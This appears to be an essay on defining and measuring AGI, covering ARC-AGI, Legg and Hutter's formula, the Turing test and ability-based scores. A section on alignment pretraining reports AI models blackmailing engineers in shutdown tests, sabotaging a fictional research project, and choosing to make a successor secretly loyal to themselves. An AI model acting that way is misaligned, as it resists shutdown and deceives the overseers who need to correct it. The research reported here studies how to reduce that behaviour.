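Others pointed to the idea's history. The computer scientist Yorick Wilks (2019), in *Is There Danger Ahead With AI?*, called superintelligence a staple of science fiction but traced it to Good and to a warning Turing gave in 1951. A third response was to examine the reasoning. Idle Words' *Superintelligence*, a talk about Nick Bostrom's 2014 book, calls the computer that takes over the world a "staple scifi trope", then sets out the premises of Bostrom's argument so that the audience can judge them. This is the fairest approach, because an event's appearance in fiction is not evidence that it will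 or won't happen. Moon landings, for example, appeared in stories long before the first one took place.

Ng's joke included a serious claim that the problem was too distant to work on. That claim has not held up, since by 2025 AI models were blackmailing fictional engineers in Anthropic's shutdown tests. The stigma of science fiction has lasted longer. In his 2024 essay, Amodei uses "powerful AI" instead of "AGI", partly because of the older term's "sci-fi baggage".

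### What stories about AI do to language models

Large language models are trained on text that includes many stories about machines that turn on people, so fiction could shape AI without influencing any researcher. Two groups tested this in 2026.

In *Alignment Pretraining*, Tice, Radmard and colleagues (2026) trained four versions of a fairly small language model from scratch, varying only the text about AI in the training data. The first version was trained on ordinary web text. For the second, they removed most text about AI, including passages about characters such as HAL. The other two were trained on ordinary text plus about 1% artificial documents, which showed AI systems in high-stakes situations, misbehaving in one version and behaving well in the other.

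The researchers then gave each model 4,174 situations with two possible actions. In one, the model has to design its own successor and can make it loyal either to the developers' goals or, secretly, to its own. The artificial documents covered situations like those in about two-thirds of the questions. The other questions tested whether the effect spread to new situations. Tice and colleagues measured how often each model chose the harmful action:

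| What the model read about AI | Situations like those in the added documents | Other situations |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 45% | 40% |
| Most text about AI removed | 31% | 22% |
| Extra documents about AI misbehaving | 51% | 40% |
| Extra documents about AI behaving well | 9% | 6% |

Good examples had a much larger effect than bad ones, and the effect of the bad ones did not spread to new situations. The effect of good examples also persisted after later training as a chat assistant. When instructed to be helpful, honest and harmless, the model trained on good examples chose the harmful action 9% of the time, compared with 34% for the model trained on ordinary text. Oddly, the model trained on extra bad examples also did better than the ordinary one after this later training.

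This is good evidence that the text about AI in a model's training data affects how it answers such questions. It is weaker evidence about fiction in particular, because the added documents included research papers, news articles and textbook chapters as well as science-fiction passages and film summaries, and the filter removed non-fiction about AI as well as stories about characters like HAL. The models were also far less capable than the best available, and they chose between two written answers rather than taking actions.

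According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, Claude Opus 4 resorted to blackmail in up to 96% of runs of the company's shutdown test. In a longer account of the same research, also titled *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in the safety training, which consisted almost entirely of ordinary chats, while the test put the model in control of software tools. They think the model treated the unfamiliar situation as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as it expected an AI in such a story to behave. In a related test, Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The researchers write that the model's expectations of how an AI would behave "most likely" came from science fiction.

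They then trained a model on new stories, written by another model, in which an AI follows Anthropic's principles for Claude. The stories were not specifically about blackmail or sabotage. IFLScience reports that the trained model sabotaged a fictional cancer research project about 45% of the time, down from over 65%. In a larger experiment, training on stories and documents about Claude's principles cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

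*Anthropic says ‘evil AI’ stories were responsible for Claude’s blackmail attempts* (Leistner, 2026, Euronews) overstates what these results show. Stories about well-behaved machines could improve a model's conduct even if it had never read about a bad one. Training without any stories also worked. After Kutasov and colleagues had Claude practise advising users on ethical dilemmas, its average rate of misconduct on three tests fell from 22% to about 1%. To show that stories about evil AI caused the blackmail, researchers would have to train two models that were identical except that one had read no fiction about AI.

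Some AI researchers now train language models on science fiction. Tice and colleagues drew part of their training text from a collection of several hundred thousand stories about well-behaved AI, which a group called Hyperstition had compiled for this purpose.

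## Can general intelligence be defined mathematically and tested with unfamiliar puzzles?

Researchers have written a formula for general intelligence, but nobody can calculate its value for any real system. The ARC-AGI series, a set of puzzles and games that François Chollet began in 2019, is a practical alternative. In March 2026, almost every AI system failed at the newest games. By September, one system was finishing nearly all of them in fewer moves than a typical successful human player.

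### A formula for every possible agent

Shane Legg, who suggested the name "artificial general intelligence", devised the formula with the computer scientist Marcus Hutter. In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) started from definitions of intelligence that psychologists and AI researchers had proposed. They condensed these into one idea, the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, then translated each part into mathematics.

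Legg and Hutter define an agent as anything that chooses actions, including an animal or a person pushing buttons. An environment responds to each action with an observation and a reward. In one example, the environment tosses two coins and the player wins a dollar for guessing the number of heads. With fair coins, the best guess is always one head. A good player who kept seeing two heads would suspect that the coins were biased and guess two instead. Almost any task fits this pattern if the reward represents success. Legg and Hutter limit the total reward in each environment to 1 so that no environment can outweigh the rest.

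An agent's intelligence, written Υ (upsilon), is a weighted sum of its results:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

Here π is the agent, μ is an environment, and V is the total reward the agent can expect to earn there. Σ means the sum over every environment a computer could simulate. K is the length, in bits, of the shortest program that describes the environment. Each extra bit halves the environment's weight, so simple environments count the most.

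The weighting is meant to reward agents that prefer simple explanations. If a test shows the numbers 2, 4, 6, 8 and asks for the next one, most people say 10. Legg and Hutter give a longer formula that fits the same four numbers but continues with 58, which any intelligence test would mark as wrong. An agent that favours simple explanations will do well in simple environments, which count most toward its score.

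Suppose there were only three environments, with K equal to 1, 2 and 3. Their weights would be 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8. A specialist that scores 1 in the first and 0 in the others gets 0.5. An agent that scores 0.6 in all three gets 0.6 × 0.875, or 0.525, so it ranks slightly higher. A specialist in the third environment gets only 0.125. Deep Blue resembles this last agent, because the rules of chess take a fairly long program to describe and it would score very low anywhere else. Legg and Hutter conclude that a crude learning program that only keeps a table of which actions led to rewards would be more intelligent than Deep Blue.

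Unlike most definitions of AGI, the formula does not refer to humans. Legg and Hutter wonder whether humans would score much better than some learning algorithms, since much of the brain is specialised for handling information from human senses. The formula also has no threshold for AGI, so it could rank two machines without showing whether either was an AGI.

### Why nobody can calculate the score

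The main obstacle is calculating K, the length of the shortest program that works. Finding a working program shows that K is no greater than that program's length, but proving that no shorter program works is harder. The obvious method is to run all the shorter programs and check their output, but some of them never stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can identify which.

No cleverer method can get around this. Suppose a program a few thousand bits long could calculate K for any string of digits. Somebody could then add a few lines to make it search for a string whose K is at least a million and print the first one it finds. The whole program would still be only a few thousand bits long, so the string it prints would have a K of a few thousand at most, which is a contradiction. A longer program for K would fail in the same way with a higher target, so no such program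 can exist.

The other difficulty is that a program's length depends on the language it is written in or, in Legg and Hutter's terms, on the "reference machine" that runs it. One machine can imitate another using a translation program, so switching machines changes K by at most a fixed number of bits. This hardly matters for a string of a trillion digits, but it can matter a great deal in the formula, where ten extra bits reduce an environment's weight about a thousandfold.

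In the toy case, a different reference machine might give the first environment a K of 3 and the third a K of 1. The specialist in the first would then fall from 0.5 to 0.125, and the specialist in the third would rise from 0.125 to 0.5. A designer could even build a machine on which chess had a one-bit program, which would give Deep Blue a high score. Legg and Hutter acknowledge that the ranking of agents can change in this way, but they expect the effect to be small for highly intelligent agents as long as the reference machine is simple. They found no fully satisfactory way to choose that machine.

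Legg and Hutter reply that they were offering a definition, not a test. Similarly, mathematicians define a random sequence as one with no pattern, although nobody can check for every pattern, and they improve their tests for randomness without weakening the definition. This is a reasonable defence of the formula as theory, but the formula still can't be used to test whether a particular machine is an AGI.

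José Hernández-Orallo, a Spanish computer scientist, had already built a usable test from similar ideas. In his C-Test, from 1998, test-takers find the missing letter in a sequence. The sequence a, d, g, j has a complexity of 9, and the answer is m. The sequence a, a, z, c, y, e, x alternates between two simpler sequences, so the answer is g, and its complexity is 12. The C-Test replaces K with a measure that also counts how long a program takes to run. This avoids the problem of programs that never stop, so a computer can calculate the complexity of each question. People who took the test got plausible results.

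Legg and Hutter objected that the test taker only studies a pattern and never has to act. They wrote that success in the real world requires being "more than an insightful spectator". In 2010 Hernández-Orallo and David Dowe proposed an interactive test meant for people, animals and machines. It would place the test taker in a series of small artificial environments that became more complex as the test taker succeeded. The examiner could stop at any time, but a longer test would give a better estimate of intelligence. AI companies never adopted it as a standard, and the best-known test of general intelligence in machines was based on a different definition of intelligence.

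### Intelligence as efficient learning

Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, objected to judging intelligence by skill. Developers can reach any level of skill at a given task by building in knowledge about it or by supplying unlimited training data. A high score then reflects that knowledge or data, and it may show very little about how the system would handle other tasks.

The difference between skill and intelligence is easy to overlook because skill is good evidence of intelligence in humans. Nobody is born knowing chess, so a strong player must have learned it with abilities that would also help in learning many other things. Deep Blue had no such abilities, and the intelligence behind its play belonged to its engineers. Legg and Hutter had noted that if the rules of chess changed, Kasparov would still be formidable, while Deep Blue would be useless until people reworked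 it.

IQ tests have the same weakness when a machine takes them. In the 1960s, a program called ANALOGY solved geometric puzzles like those in IQ tests. Thomas Evans, who wrote the program, had worked out how to solve that type of puzzle and coded the method, so the test in effect measured his ability. Chollet therefore wanted tasks that were new to both the system and its developers.

Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires new skills, taking account of what it already knew and how much practice it had. Suppose two programs with the same built-in knowledge reach the same standard at an unfamiliar game, one after ten rounds and the other after ten million. By this definition, the first is far more intelligent, although they are equally skilled. A system also gets more credit for tasks that differ more from anything it has met before. Chollet's formula for this relies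 on program lengths, as Legg and Hutter's does, so nobody can calculate it exactly either. Unlike theirs, his idea of generality covers only tasks within human experience.

*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), an essay in the form of a dialogue, accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that it is all people ordinarily mean by the word. The distinction matters because a machine might need a million times as much practice as a person and still, after getting it, be able to do every job in an office. Such a machine would meet a definition of AGI based on paid work but fail Chollet's.

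### Puzzles made of coloured grids

Chollet published the first set of puzzles, now called ARC-AGI-1, with his paper. Each puzzle shows a few pairs of grids, with up to 30 by 30 cells in ten colours. The test taker has to find the rule that turns each input into its output and apply it to a new input. A much smaller puzzle of the same type might look like this, with letters for colours and dots for empty cells:

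```
             Input      Output

Example 1    R . .      . . .
             . . B      . . .
             . . .      R . B

Example 2    . G .      . . .
             . G .      . G .
             . . .      . G .

Test         Y . B        ?
             Y . .
             . . .
```

One rule that fits both examples is that coloured cells fall until something stops them. The first example would also fit a rule that moves every coloured cell to the bottom row, but in the second, one of the green cells ends up in the middle row, on top of the other. In the answer, the two yellow cells therefore fill the middle and bottom of the left column, and the blue cell sits in the bottom right corner.

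Solving these puzzles requires no language or facts about the world, only basic notions that psychologists call core knowledge, such as that objects persist when they move and that one can rest on another. Each puzzle has its own rule, so memorising the answers to old ones doesn't help.

The puzzles were easy for people but remained very hard for machines for five years. The winning program in a 2020 contest solved about 20% of them by trying huge numbers of combinations of handwritten operations. Language models did worse. ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reports scores of 0% for GPT-3 in 2020 and 5% for GPT-4o in 2024. In December 2024, OpenAI's o3, a model that reasoned at length before answering, scored 75.7%. It reached 87.5% with 172 times as much computation.

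ARC Prize, the foundation Chollet co-founded to run the tests, released ARC-AGI-2 in March 2025. Its puzzles had the same format but more complicated rules, and people needed about five minutes per puzzle instead of thirty seconds. The best entry in ARC Prize's 2025 contest scored 24%. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the winner of the next contest, whose results came out on 4 December 2026, scored 91.25%.

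It is harder to say what this progress means. In *ARC-AGI-3*, the ARC Prize Foundation (2026) says it believes that developers have trained their models on large numbers of similar puzzles, whether on purpose or not. A developer can have a model invent puzzles, check the solutions automatically, train on the successful ones and repeat. Millions of examples can cover the possible rules so densely that a new puzzle closely resembles those used in training. The foundation noticed that Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, which is ARC's colour code, although the instructions had mentioned neither ARC nor the code.

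This is good evidence that Gemini had seen ARC material, though not that it had seen the hidden puzzles. Faisal also reports that a network with only 76 million parameters, trained from scratch, scored 35.69% on the public ARC-AGI-2 leaderboard. GPT-3 was more than two thousand times larger. A network that small cannot have nearly the breadth of a modern language model, so a respectable score on these puzzles does not require general intelligence. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) warns that the ARC tests may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle, and that warning now looks justified for the grid puzzles.

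### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, which the foundation launched in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with small video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in 16 colours and can press a few keys, undo a move or click on a cell. Nobody explains the rules or says what counts as winning.

The foundation wanted to test exploration, modelling, goal-setting and planning together. In a maze with guards, for example, a player would press keys to find out what moves and how the guards behave. The player would also have to guess that reaching a certain square ends the level, then plan a route and revise it when a guard blocks the way. Later levels combine the rules of earlier ones. The game is turn-based, so quick reactions are no advantage.

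Twenty-five of the games are public. The other 110 are hidden, harder, and use mostly different rules. Half of the hidden games are for the foundation's contest, and the other half, the "semi-private" set, are for testing companies' models. Those tests run on the companies' own servers, so there is some risk of leaks.

The foundation paid 486 members of the public to try 414 candidate games at a test centre in San Francisco. Ten people tried each game, and the foundation considered it for the benchmark only if at least two of them finished every level. The foundation bases its statement that humans can solve 100% of the games on this result, which is true of people collectively but does not mean that a typical person can finish all of them.

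Scores depend on the number of moves. For each level, the human baseline is roughly the median number of moves among the people who completed it. The scoring rule divides the baseline by the AI system's number of moves and squares the result. If the baseline is 10 moves, a system that takes 20 gets 25% for that level, and one that takes 100 gets 1%, so a system that eventually completes a level by trying moves at random gets almost no credit.

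Later levels also carry more weight. In a game with five levels, the first counts for 1/15 of the score and the fifth for 5/15. A system that completes only the first three levels can get at most 6/15, or 40%. Playing faster than the baseline earns a small bonus, which cannot make up for unfinished levels.

The baseline is demanding because it excludes everyone who failed the level. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) estimated from the foundation's records that the average human tester would have scored 48%. A system that scores 50% might therefore perform as well as an ordinary person, although the scale makes it look only half as good.

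The rule also covers only part of Chollet's definition. It counts the experience a system gains during the game but not the far larger amount it gained in training, which no person could match in many lifetimes. Hiding the games prevents a model from practising on them but does not make its starting knowledge equal to a person's. The score also excludes the cost of computing. GPT-6 Astra's best run in September cost $18,817 for 55 games, or about $340 each, while ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* puts the cost of a human attempt at about $13.

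### The argument over memory

When ARC-AGI-3 appeared, the best of the leading models, Claude Opus 4.6, scored 0.5%. Newer models scored little better at first. The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors* describes the foundation's study of 160 runs by GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, which both still scored below 1%. In July, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8%.

This puzzled OpenAI, because Sol had solved a long-standing problem in mathematics and finished a Pokémon game. Its researchers traced much of the trouble to the harness, the software around a model that gives it the task, stores its notes and carries out its actions. ARC Prize's harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every move. Sol still received a list of its past moves with brief notes, but it had to work out the game again each time. Once the conversation passed 175,000 characters,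 the harness also began to delete the oldest moves.

OpenAI reran the public games with two settings it uses in its own products. One keeps the model's private reasoning from move to move. The other, called compaction, summarises old material when space runs short instead of deleting it. Sol's score rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model wrote about a sixth as much text.

ARC Prize had reasons to keep its harness plain. It tested Claude Opus 4.6 with a harness, built by researchers at Duke University, that let a model search its own history by running code. On public games that the Duke team had not worked with, the harness raised the score from 0% to 97.1% in one game and left it at 0% in another. ARC Prize concluded that a specially engineered harness may not help on unfamiliar games, and that its results partly reflect the intelligence of the people who designed it.

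Public games are especially easy to target. In *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*, Zeng, Wang and colleagues had Claude models write each game's rules as a program, test the program against what happened and use it to plan. When the first model did badly on a game, they reran the game with a stronger model and kept the better score. Their result shows how much good engineering can get out of an existing model, but it is weak evidence about general intelligence because anyone can study the public games in advance. The foundation released a program that scores 100% on them just by replaying human moves.

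OpenAI's two settings are different because they contain no information about the games. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, Chollet accepted this distinction, ruling out harnesses made for the benchmark but allowing general settings that any customer can use. He admitted that comparisons might be less equal when companies use different settings, but thought this acceptable if testers reported the settings and the cost.

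ARC Prize then began to test models in both ways. Its Standard harness lets a model carry forward only the notes it chooses to write. Its Provider Adapter also preserves the private reasoning and uses compaction. The table gives the main results, with December's figures from Faisal:

| Model | Date (2026) | Without preserved reasoning | With preserved reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol, semi-private games | July | 7.8% | Not reported |
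| GPT-5.6 Sol, public games | July | 13.3% | 38.3% |
| GPT-6 Astra, semi-private games | September | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | December | 70.3% | 100% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | December | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | December | 81.2% | Not reported |

### Which score measures the model?

Constantin (2026), in *Astra's AGI score came from a harness, not the model*, correctly points out that many reports compare Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, although the two scores come from different harnesses. With the plain harness, Sol scored 7.8% and Astra scored 62.7%.

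The headline is overstated, however. Sol had the same kind of help in OpenAI's July experiment and scored only 38.3%, on easier games than Astra played. OpenAI ran that experiment itself, so the two setups may not be identical, but a difference of more than sixty points is too large to attribute to software details. Preserved reasoning helps a model use what it has learned about a game, but the model still has to work out the rules.

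Constantin's best evidence is that Astra scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter even when its reasoning effort was set to "none", 34 points higher than its score at maximum effort with the Standard harness. Much of the effort in the Standard harness probably goes into repeating reasoning that the model had already done a move earlier. OpenAI had seen this with Sol, which took less time to reason about each move once it had access to its earlier reasoning. ARC Prize's figures also fit this explanation. On games that Astra solved with both harnesses, the runs with preserved reasoning used about half as many tokens, the small chunks of text that models process.

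Every score depends on both the model and its harness, since a model without any harness could not play a second move. Which conditions are fair depends on the claim being made. The 99.9% score is the right one for judging whether an AI system can learn an unfamiliar game as efficiently as a person, because the human testers could remember their earlier moves. The Provider Adapter also resembles how customers use the model.

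The 62.7% is the better figure for comparing companies, because every model gets the same interface. It also measures how well a model can decide what it will need to know later and write it down. ARC Prize believes a future AGI should be able to solve the games under these conditions. No model had done so by December, when Claude Fable 5.2 led with 81.2%.

Astra's notes show that it had learned something about the games rather than just trying moves. It invented a compact shorthand for each one. In a game with extending mechanisms, it wrote plans such as "extend8 to3; retract10 to2", which lists changes to the parts coloured 8 and 10 in order. In a separate trial, ARC Prize let it write and run code. For a maze with guards and moving patrols, Astra wrote one program to find routes, another for combat and a third to predict the patrols. ARC Prize does not compare that trial with the human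 results, because the people had no such tools or even scratch paper.

Smaller systems have also made progress on the games, with much more preparation. The 2026 contest required entrants to work offline on limited hardware, and Faisal reports that the winner scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes an entry that scored 75.56% on the contest's public leaderboard using a freely available Chinese model. Its agents kept files of confirmed rules, rejected hypotheses and reusable code. Frieder attributes the result to many design and training choices, none decisive on its own. Because this system was built for the contest, its score is, by Chollet's standard, weaker evidence of general intelligence than a similar score from a model that nobody had prepared for it.

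### Why a perfect score is not proof of AGI

With the Provider Adapter and maximum reasoning effort, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize, which made the test, had expected that even an AI able to finish the games would need far more moves than a person. It called the result a major milestone and acknowledged that its prediction had been wrong for the most advanced models.

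It nevertheless declined to call Astra an AGI, and it had said at the launch of ARC-AGI-3 that a perfect score would not prove AGI. The games are small and self-contained. Each has a definite goal, and the same move in the same situation always has the same effect. Few tasks outside a game are like that. A person starting a new job often has to cope for months with vague aims, unreliable information and colleagues who change their minds.

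A test of this kind gives stronger evidence when a system fails than when it passes. A machine that cannot learn a simple game that ordinary people pick up in ten minutes falls short of Chollet's definition of AGI, which ARC Prize uses, but learning the game shows only that the machine can learn that sort of game. The same reasoning would apply to any fixed set of tasks, not just in Astra's case.

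Other people did treat Astra's score as a sign that AGI had arrived, and the score is some evidence for that view. It shows that current systems can do more than repeat what they saw in training, at least on problems of this size, because the hidden games were designed to be unlike the public ones and Astra had to discover their rules.

### A test that keeps changing

ARC Prize is developing ARC-AGI-4, which it hopes to release in early 2027. It will be the fourth version in under eight years, and the replacements are coming faster. ARC-AGI-1 remained difficult for AI for five years, ARC-AGI-2 for less than two and ARC-AGI-3 for about six months. To anyone who thinks AI has already reached human level, this looks like changing the standard whenever AI meets it.

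Chollet discussed an older version of this complaint in 2019. The writer Pamela McCorduck had observed that whenever a computer mastered something, such as playing good checkers, a chorus of critics said "that's not thinking". Chollet argued that the critics were right, because skill at checkers is not the same as intelligence, and only a task that involved learning new skills across a broad range could demonstrate intelligence.

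That reply works for checkers and chess, but it is less convincing for ARC. Chollet designed these puzzles to test learning itself, and wrote that they could measure "a human-like form of general fluid intelligence", the ability to reason about unfamiliar problems. If machines now pass, either they have some of that intelligence or the puzzles did not measure it as well as he hoped. Evidence that the machines were trained on similar puzzles supports the second explanation for ARC-AGI-1 and 2, but it is a weaker objection to Astra's result on the hidden games of ARC-AGI-3, whose content and rules were new.

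The foundation instead says the series as a whole measures the "residual gap" between current AI and human-level AGI, which is bound to move as AI improves. On this view, passing any one version would not show that AI has reached human-level AGI. Each version tests something that is easy for people and hard for machines, and it has served its purpose once machines can do it too. The foundation said this when it launched ARC-AGI-3, before any model had scored 1%, so it did not change its position to avoid an unwelcome result.

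A drawback of this answer is that no score on any version of the test could show that AGI had arrived. The only evidence would be that the designers kept looking for tasks that ordinary people can learn and machines cannot, and stopped finding them. How hard they had looked would be a matter of judgement.

ARC-AGI-4 may also change what the series compares machines with. Faisal reports that it will focus on invention, with tasks that require new ideas and not just known ones. The first three versions relied on tasks that members of the public could solve without training. Many people never invent anything important. If the new tasks are too hard for most people, a machine could fail ARC-AGI-4 and still learn as well as the average person.

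## Can a machine be scored against human mental abilities?

The ARC tests compare how well machines and people work out unfamiliar puzzles and games. Other researchers have tried to compare them across the whole range of human mental abilities. The best-known attempt scored GPT-5 at 57% in 2025. Such a score depends heavily on which people the machine has to match and how the examiner combines the separate marks. Nobody has yet shown that tests designed for people measure the same abilities in machines.

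### The imitation game

In 1950 Alan Turing proposed a game to replace the question of whether machines can think. A judge exchanges typed messages with two hidden witnesses, a person and a machine, and each tries to convince the judge that it is the person. If judges cannot reliably pick out the human, the machine passes. The judge may ask about anything, including chess and poetry, so Turing thought the game could cover almost any field of human endeavour.

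Jones and Bergen (2026), in *Large language models pass a standard three-party Turing test*, ran the game with 126 psychology undergraduates in San Diego and 158 people from Prolific, a website that recruits paid research participants. Each participant played eight rounds, four as the judge and four as the human witness. The judge saw both conversations side by side and had five minutes to decide. The results cover 1,023 games.

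The machines were GPT-4.5, GPT-4o, Meta's Llama 3.1 and ELIZA, a chatbot from the 1960s that follows simple handwritten rules. The language models received some background information and an instruction to convince the judge that they were human. In some games, GPT-4.5 and Llama were also told to play a character, an introverted young person who knew internet culture and used slang. A later experiment with 205 new participants lasted fifteen minutes per game and used GPT-5, because OpenAI had retired GPT-4.5. The table shows how often the judge took the machine for the human:

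| Machine | Five minutes | Fifteen minutes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, playing a character | 73% | Not tested |
| GPT-5, playing a character | Not tested | 59% |
| Llama 3.1, playing a character | 56% | 56% |
| Llama 3.1, no character | 38% | Not tested |
| GPT-4.5, no character | 36% | Not tested |
| ELIZA | 23% | 17% |
| GPT-4o, no character | 21% | Not tested |

Judges chose GPT-4.5 over a real person as the human in almost three games out of four. Random guessing would have produced that choice half the time, so GPT-4.5 more than passed. The judges usually recognised ELIZA as a machine, so they were not just guessing.

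Few people took this as the arrival of AGI, and the table shows one good reason. GPT-4.5's success rate doubled when it had a character to play, although its abilities were the same. Without a character, GPT-4o did no better than a program from the 1960s. Judges made small talk in 61% of games and tested knowledge or reasoning in only 12%, so most of them weren't testing intelligence in Turing's sense. Not knowing something was one of the most reliable signs that a witness was human, so a machine has to hide some of its knowledge to pass, which is an odd requirement for a test of general intelligence.

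Jones and Bergen argue that GPT-4.5 didn't win by tricks alone, because it had to seem more human than a real person who was talking to the same judge. But nobody had told the human witnesses to play a character, and Jones and Bergen suggest that these people might have matched GPT-4.5 with such instructions. They conclude that the game measures humanlikeness, meaning how well a witness fits the judge's expectations of people and machines. Those expectations will change, so a machine that passes now could fail later without getting any worse.

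### Levels of AGI

In *Levels of AGI* (2023), Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues at Google DeepMind reviewed nine earlier ideas of AGI, including Turing's. They rejected the Turing test as a test of AGI because in practice it often shows how easy people are to fool. They wanted a definition based on what a system can do, regardless of whether it thinks like a person or has been put to use. The definition would cover mental tasks but not physical ones, and would require some metacognition, or knowledge of one's own thinking, such as knowing when to ask for help.

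Morris and colleagues proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. The table gives their examples from 2023, when they thought no general system had got past the first level:

| Level | Required performance | Narrow example | General example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Emerging | Equal to an unskilled person or somewhat better | SHRDLU, an early blocks-world program | ChatGPT |
| 2. Competent | At least the 50th percentile of skilled adults | Siri | None |
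| 3. Expert | At least the 90th percentile | Grammarly, a spelling and grammar checker | None |
| 4. Exceptional (originally "Virtuoso") | At least the 99th percentile | Deep Blue | None |
| 5. Superhuman | Better than every human | AlphaFold, which predicts the shapes of proteins | None; this would be superintelligence |

"Skilled adults" means people who already have the skill in question. Morris and colleagues would compare a system's written English only with that of people who are literate and fluent in English. This makes the Competent level harder to reach than it sounds, because a system that writes computer programs has to match the median programmer rather than the median adult, who cannot program.

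The scale helps explain why people disagree about whether a system is an AGI. Morris and colleagues place Agüera y Arcas's claim that language models are already AGIs at the Emerging level, Legg's definition at Competent and OpenAI's at Exceptional. Two people could agree on everything ChatGPT could do in 2023 and still disagree about whether it was an AGI, because one was thinking of level 1 (Emerging) and the other of level 4 (Exceptional).

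Morris and colleagues grade autonomy on a separate scale. It runs from a person doing everything, through AI as a tool, a consultant, a collaborator and an expert, to an agent that works entirely on its own. More capable systems can work with more autonomy, but people don't have to allow it. A hospital could use an Expert-level system only to answer doctors' questions.

The word "most" is the scale's weak point. A system reaches a level by performing at that level on most mental tasks, but Morris and colleagues do not say which tasks count or what proportion it must manage. Suppose a system matches the top 1% of skilled adults on seven tasks in ten and an unskilled person on the other three. It is an Exceptional AGI if "most" means more than half, but only an Emerging one if "most" means nine in ten. They expect the right proportion to be very high but below 100%, since no person is good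 at everything either. They leave the exact proportion open and do not propose a test.

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, raise a different objection, that *Levels of AGI* has five grades of performance but treats generality as all or nothing. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of ways to classify agents, repeats this objection. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel grade generality too, and an agent reaches their fourth level when it can operate across most human cognitive domains. Their scale is better for describing a system that does a dozen different things and fails at the rest, but someone has to define the domains before anyone can count them.

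### Ten abilities borrowed from psychology

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) takes its list of mental abilities from the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human intelligence, which most major IQ tests now follow. Psychologists developed the theory by giving large numbers of people many different tests and looking for tests on which the same people do well. If scores on several memory tests rise and fall together, for example, psychologists infer that one underlying ability affects them all. The theory has general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom, such as remembering which words were paired together.

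Hendrycks and 32 co-authors, who include Yoshua Bengio and Gary Marcus, a frequent critic of AI companies, define AGI as AI that at least matches "the cognitive versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult". They chose ten broad abilities and gave each one a tenth of the total. A system that passes every task scores 100% and is an AGI. These are the marks, out of ten, for the two models they tested:

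| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history and culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Understanding and producing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic up to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | Holding information in mind and changing it | 2 | 4 |
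| Long-term memory storage | Keeping what it has recently learned | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently, without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and producing images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
| **Total, out of 100** | | **27** | **57** |

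These scores are now out of date, and apparently nobody has published a score for a 2026 model. In August 2026, the examples on the website that Hendrycks and colleagues maintain for the definition were still GPT-4 and GPT-5.

GPT-5's marks are very uneven. It got 29 out of 30 for knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics, which people mostly learn at school, but only 28 out of 70 for everything else. Its only zero was for storing new long-term memories, the ability that lets a new employee remember on Friday how the boss said on Monday to write reports. GPT-5 could use such an instruction within a conversation.

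Hendrycks and colleagues weighted the abilities equally to reward breadth. The list comes from the theory, but the theory doesn't show that reacting quickly matters as much to general intelligence as reasoning does. The total also depends on how finely the list divides the abilities. If the three school subjects counted as one ability among eight, GPT-5's score would fall from 57% to 47% without any change in its abilities.

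The definition deliberately covers only what well-educated people commonly know and can do, not the combined specialised knowledge of every profession. Hendrycks and colleagues call this human-level AI, as distinct from "economy-level AI", and warn that the score does not directly predict how many jobs a system could automate.

### What an average hides

Suppose a machine scores 100% on nine abilities and 0% on storing new memories. Its average is 90%, which makes it look close to being an AGI, yet it could never remember a new colleague's name the next day. Hendrycks and colleagues require 100%, so they would not call this machine an AGI, and the average is misleading only as a measure of how close it is to being one.

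A geometric mean treats the missing ability much more harshly. It multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, so a single zero makes the result zero. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, points out that both are members of one family of averages:

M(p) = [ (s₁^p + s₂^p + … + sₙ^p) / n ]^(1/p)

Here each s is the score for one ability, n is the number of abilities, and p determines how far strong abilities can make up for weak ones. When p is 1, the formula gives the ordinary average. As p approaches 0, it gives the geometric mean, and at −1 it gives the harmonic mean, which penalizes weak abilities even more. For two abilities scored 90 and 10, the three results are 50, 30 and 18. If both scores are 50, every version gives 50.

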